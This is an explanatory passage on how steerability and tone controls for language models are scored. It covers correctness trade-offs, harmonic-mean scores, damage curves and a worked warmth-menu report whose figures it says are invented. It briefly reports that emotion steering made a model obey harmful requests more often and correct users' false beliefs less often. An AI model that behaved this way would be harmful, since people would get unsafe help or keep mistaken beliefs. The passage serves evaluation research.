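The best data on steerability and correctness together come from mathematics, where a program can check both the answer and its form. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 420 problems to 23 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each problem came with one to three requirements, such as using no commas or answering in Chinese.

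The most compliant model, Qwen3-14B, met every requirement in 50.7% of its answers and solved 64.3% of the problems. Given only those two rates, the share of answers that did both could be anywhere from 15% to 50.7%. Without the requirements, the model solved 71.4% of the problems. Adding the requirements to the prompt lowered accuracy in 21 of the 23 models.

For four models, Fu and colleagues also sorted the answers into four groups: correct and compliant, correct only, compliant only, and neither. Fewer answers were both correct and compliant than were correct only or compliant only, which they interpret as models giving up one goal for the other. But low success rates can produce this pattern without any trade-off. One of the four, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, complied 22.1% of the time and was correct 36.4% of the time. If compliance and correctness were unrelated, 8% of its answers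 would be both, 28% correct only and 14% compliant only.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions and then rewarded it for correct answers. Its average accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 32.8%, while the share of its answers that met every requirement fell from 16.0% to 7.6%. That share fell by one or two points in three other models, a difference of five to nine answers out of 420, which could be chance.

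Repeating the requirements at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised its compliance from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%. The share of answers that were both compliant and correct could have been anywhere from 14% to 44% before the change and from 23% to 59% after it, so we can't tell from the two rates whether users would be better off.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and also found that reasoning could make them worse at following instructions. Newer results are more favourable to reasoning. In *ComplexIF*, turning reasoning on helped two Qwen3.5 models, and more reasoning helped GPT-OSS 120B, although even the best setting passed fewer than 40% of the tasks. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) warns that average accuracy can hide losses on particular constraints.

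These studies answer different questions. Training a model only on mathematics can weaken its instruction following, but that doesn't mean a finished model follows instructions worse when it reasons. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that tests of such training should check whether it preserves the joint behaviour users need, not only the separate scores.

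There is less evidence about tone. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) retracts an earlier claim that reasoning makes emotional support worse. That claim came from comparing different models. In 11 comparisons that turned reasoning on and off within the same model, the researchers found no effect.

### The harmonic mean

Research on activation steering usually combines several ratings into one score. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could work a requested concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. An LLM judge gave each answer a 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

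score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. The harmonic mean penalises a weak rating more than an ordinary average does:

| Concept, relevance, fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Taking the harmonic mean before averaging across answers can give a different score from taking it afterwards. Suppose one answer scores 0, 2 and 2 and another scores 2, 0 and 2. Both have a harmonic mean of 0, so their average is 0. Averaging each rating across the two answers first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though neither answer is useful.

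Very different sets of answers can also have the same average score. Prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 in *AxBench*, which could mean that about 45% of the answers were perfect and the rest worthless, or that nearly all of them were mediocre.

#### A false answer can get full marks

None of the three ratings measures truth. The relevance judge is instructed to consider only the topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". A warm, well-written reply that falsely claims interviewers never mind lateness could score 2 on all three.

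The score also doesn't measure how far an answer is from the strength the user wanted. An answer gets a 2 if the concept is clearly present, so one that is slightly warmer than the user wanted and one that is gushing can both get full marks.

A tester could add correctness as a fourth rating, with 0 for a wrong answer and 2 for a right one, so that every wrong answer would score zero overall. This works only for questions with known answers, and many of the open-ended instructions in these tests have none. *Steerable by Design* instead uses one score for the concept and a separate score that combines relevance and fluency, so readers can tell weak steering from damaged answers.

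The ratings are also noisy. In a check with five people, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, about the same as the correlation among the people (0.57). The judge seems to be about as reliable as a person, but people don't agree closely. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a way to stop one rating from influencing the next. Raters judged fluency before they saw the instruction, and relevance before they saw the concept, and they couldn't go back.

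#### What AxBench found

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting had the highest average score, at 0.894, and the best fine-tuning method scored 0.741. A basic form of activation steering, which adds the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept, scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features, scored 0.165.

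*Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same score and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, so the ranking of the weaker methods isn't settled.

### Choosing the strength

A method's score depends on the steering strength. As Wu and colleagues increased the strength, answers became less relevant with every method. In the earlier layers they tested, the concept rating also fell once the strength passed a certain point.

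Testers must choose the best strength using different questions from those they use for the final score. Otherwise they pick the highest of several noisy results and report it as typical. Wu and colleagues paired each concept with ten instructions and tried 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and reported results on the other five.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, chose one strength for each method across all the concepts, using the same answers they later reported. They acknowledge that this may make the methods look better than they are. In one test, the best strength for the average-difference method was 0.8 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.2 on the larger one, so a new model needs a new search.

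### Plotting effect against damage

SteerScope, a test suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures. One is how clearly the answers express the concept, eleven cover side effects, and three cover other languages and the training data.

The side effects include changes in relevance and fluency, in general abilities such as knowledge and mathematics, and in safety. For each one, Yang and colleagues calculate the damage by subtracting the steered model's score from the unsteered model's and dividing by the length of the scale. If fluency falls from 2.0 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 2, the damage is 0.1. They reverse the sign for measures where a lower score is better, such as the share of harmful requests a model obeys. The overall damage is the average of the 11 results.

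They then plot a point for each strength, with the effect on one axis and the damage on the other. The curve through these points shows how much damage comes with each increase in effect. One method clearly beats another only if it both has a greater effect and does less damage.

No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without doing more damage overall. This was true of both models. Part of the reason for plotting both is visible in results for the larger model, in English, at each method's chosen strength. The changes are in points on the scale from 0 to 2:

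| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed prompt for all concepts | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Average difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

A-PSR learns how to change the activations and varies the strength of the change from token to token. It has the best harmonic mean, so it would rank first if that were the only score, but its answers lost five times as much relevance as those from the tailored prompt. Its average damage on this model was 0.12 across all 11 side effects in the main test.

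A team that wants the strongest possible effect might still choose A-PSR over prompting and accept the extra damage. Prompting also has only one point on the plot, because Yang and colleagues didn't vary its strength. Their fixed prompt demands the concept even if the answer makes no sense, which suggests that firmer wording would move prompting along its own curve.

#### Capability and safety

An average damage of 0.12 could mean that all 11 measures got worse by 12% of their range, or that two got worse by 66% and the other nine stayed the same. A team should look at each measure before relying on the average.

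Stronger steering generally did more damage. Still, some activation steering methods did better than prompting on individual capability tests. On the smaller model, some weak interventions even improved scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. These gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of steering.

The safety tests covered harmful requests, social bias and common misconceptions. Methods' ranks on refusing harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with their ranks on most of the other side effects, so a method that looks safe on average could still make a chatbot refuse too often.

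Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights to test whether the equal weights affected the main result. With all possible weightings equally likely, in more than 99.8% of cases no other method beat the main prompt on both effect and damage. That figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one when most of the weight fell on a few measures. A team that cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find that another method suits it better.

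SteerScope rates the concept on open-ended instructions and correctness on separate test questions, so it still doesn't measure whether the same answer succeeds at both.

#### Other languages and small training sets

Yang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the main prompt kept all of the gain in harmonic mean that it had achieved in English, while A-PSR kept 92% of its gain and the average-difference method kept 46%.

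With the average-difference method, answers in the new language expressed the concept about as strongly as in English. The drop came from answers becoming less relevant, with the loss of relevance rising from 0.27 to 0.61 points. Relevance losses grew in 11 of the 13 methods that had worked well enough in English to compare. Checking only the tone in a new language would miss these losses.

A-PSR's advantage in the harmonic mean also depends on how much training data it has. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, its gain on the larger model was 0.91, below the main prompt's 1.06.

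Both Gemma models are small and date from 2024. Most of the concepts are topics or features of text rather than tones. The tests of concept, relevance and fluency limited answers to 128 tokens and would miss damage that appears later in a long reply. Stronger models may follow prompts better, as the larger Gemma did in *AxBench*, but neither study can show how the comparison would turn out for current assistants.

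### When requests become more specific

A control that can make a model more enthusiastic may fail to make it say "hooray". *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a test built around this difference. Each target has three levels: what to express, such as enthusiasm; how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis; and a particular word or phrase that must appear, such as "hooray".

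Xu and colleagues presented the work at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on personality, sentiment and features of language. An LLM judge rated the answers from 0 to 4 on concept, instruction following and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these ratings for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three subjects. RePS is a vector trained on pairs of good and bad answers.

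| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Average difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

These averages come from the paper's results table. Its text gives slightly lower ones for activation steering at the first and third levels.

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often weakens as requests become more specific, but in this table that is true only of activation steering. The two vectors matched prompting on the broadest requests and did worse than prompting on more specific ones. A prompt can name the required word, while a vector made from many different texts probably captures their general tone and little about any one word.

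For a warmth control, this suggests using a vector or slider only for general warmth and putting specific instructions, such as "acknowledge the problem before giving advice", in the prompt. The test used one target at a time and single replies, so it doesn't show how well the two would work together.

### Setting a minimum standard

Another way to combine scores is to reject any control that damages the text too much, then compare the effects of the rest. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* steered Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions such as joy and anger, and excluded any method whose average fluency was below 4 out of 5.

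| Method | Answers with the intended emotion | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Vector in all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector in all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 |

The strongest vector produced the intended emotion most often, but the rule excludes it because its text was so poor. Prompting did best among the methods that passed, but it gave less control over intensity than the vector, whose effect changed more smoothly with its strength. With no examples in the prompt, raising the requested intensity from medium to high increased the share of answers with the intended emotion only from 74.6% to 77.5%.

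A minimum average score can still let bad replies through. If 15% of replies scored 1 for fluency and the rest scored 5, the average would be 4.4.

Fluency is also a poor measure of safety or correctness. Steering towards joy, with either prompts or vectors, made the model more likely to obey harmful requests. Steering towards joy or anger made it less likely to correct false information in a question. Steering towards anger made the model's replies more toxic but less likely to leak private information. A team testing a cheerful tone therefore needs separate minimum standards for safety and correctness.

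### A worked report for a warmth setting

Suppose a team is building a warmth menu with three settings: Less, Default and More (all figures below are invented). Default replies average 3 on a seven-point warmth scale, and the team wants 2 for Less and 5 for More. An LLM judge, checked against human ratings, scores each reply. The team counts a reply as having the requested warmth if it scores 1 or 2 for Less, or 4, 5 or 6 for More. Before testing, the team also decides that neither Less nor More may reduce correctness by more than 3 percentage points.

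#### Choosing between three rules

The team tries four instructions for More on 500 questions with known answers. Default gets 440 of them right.

| Instruction | Requested warmth | Correct | Both | Harmonic mean of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 210 | 438 | 184 | 0.568 |
| Medium | 390 | 430 | 340 | 0.818 |
| Strong | 430 | 395 | 345 | 0.824 |
| Very strong | 240 | 350 | 168 | 0.569 |

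The strong instruction does better than the medium one on a single score and, by five answers, on the joint count, but it also gives 35 more wrong answers. The joint count can't reflect this because it treats a warm, wrong answer and a cool, correct one as equal failures.

The minimum-correctness rule excludes the strong instruction, which is 9 points below Default. It allows the mild and medium instructions, and medium produces the requested warmth far more often than mild. The rule's drawback is its sharp cut-off, which allows a fall of 2.9 points but not one of 3.1, though users wouldn't notice the difference.

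On the full curve, going from mild to medium gives 180 more replies with the requested warmth and 8 more wrong answers. Going from medium to strong gives only 40 more replies with the requested warmth and 35 more wrong answers. The second step is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is less than about 1.14 times (40 / 35) as bad as a reply with the wrong warmth. For nearly any product that gives advice, a wrong answer is much worse than that, so the team chooses medium.

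The curve gives the most information, but someone still has to decide how much a wrong answer matters. The most practical approach is to set the minimum first, use the curve to choose among the options that meet it, and keep a single score for quick comparisons during development.

#### Reporting the result

The team now tests the menu on 3,000 new questions. It had used the first 500 to help choose the instruction, and 500 were too few to check a 3-point limit.

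The team also asks 600 separate questions in which a sad user states a false belief. The figures after ± are 95% margins of error.

| Measure | Less | Default | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warmth | 2.1 (target 2) | 3.0 | 4.5 (target 5) |
| Average length | 116 words | 120 words | 131 words |
| Requested warmth | 81.0% ± 1.4 | no target | 77.0% ± 1.5 |
| Correct | 88.2% | 88.0% | 86.2% |
| Change from Default, in points | +0.2 ± 0.8 | | −1.8 ± 1.0 |
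| Joint success | 71.5% ± 1.6 | no target | 66.0% ± 1.7 |
| Correct, sad user with a false belief | 75.3% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Change from Default, in points | +0.3 ± 2.1 | | −5.0 ± 3.1 |

More raised warmth by three-quarters of the requested amount and made replies 9% longer. The report should also divide the 3,000 answers under More into four groups:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requested warmth | 1,980 | 330 |
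| Other warmth | 606 | 84 |

The 330 warm but incorrect answers deserve the closest reading, since a friendly tone may make a mistake more convincing. Better wording might fix the 606 correct answers with the wrong warmth.

Finally, 80 people try to reach one target with the menu and a text box, and another with the text box alone. Blind raters are satisfied with 49 of the results made with the menu and 41 of those made without it, a difference of 10 percentage points. Because 22 people succeed only with the menu and 14 only without it, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the team can't yet claim that the menu helps people.

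The Less setting passes the correctness limit on both sets of questions. The More setting passes on the ordinary questions, where the true fall in correctness is probably between 0.8 and 2.8 points, but it does not pass on the questions where a sad user is mistaken. The team should hold More back, add an instruction to correct false beliefs kindly but clearly, and repeat the whole test on new questions, because the instruction could also change the warmth.
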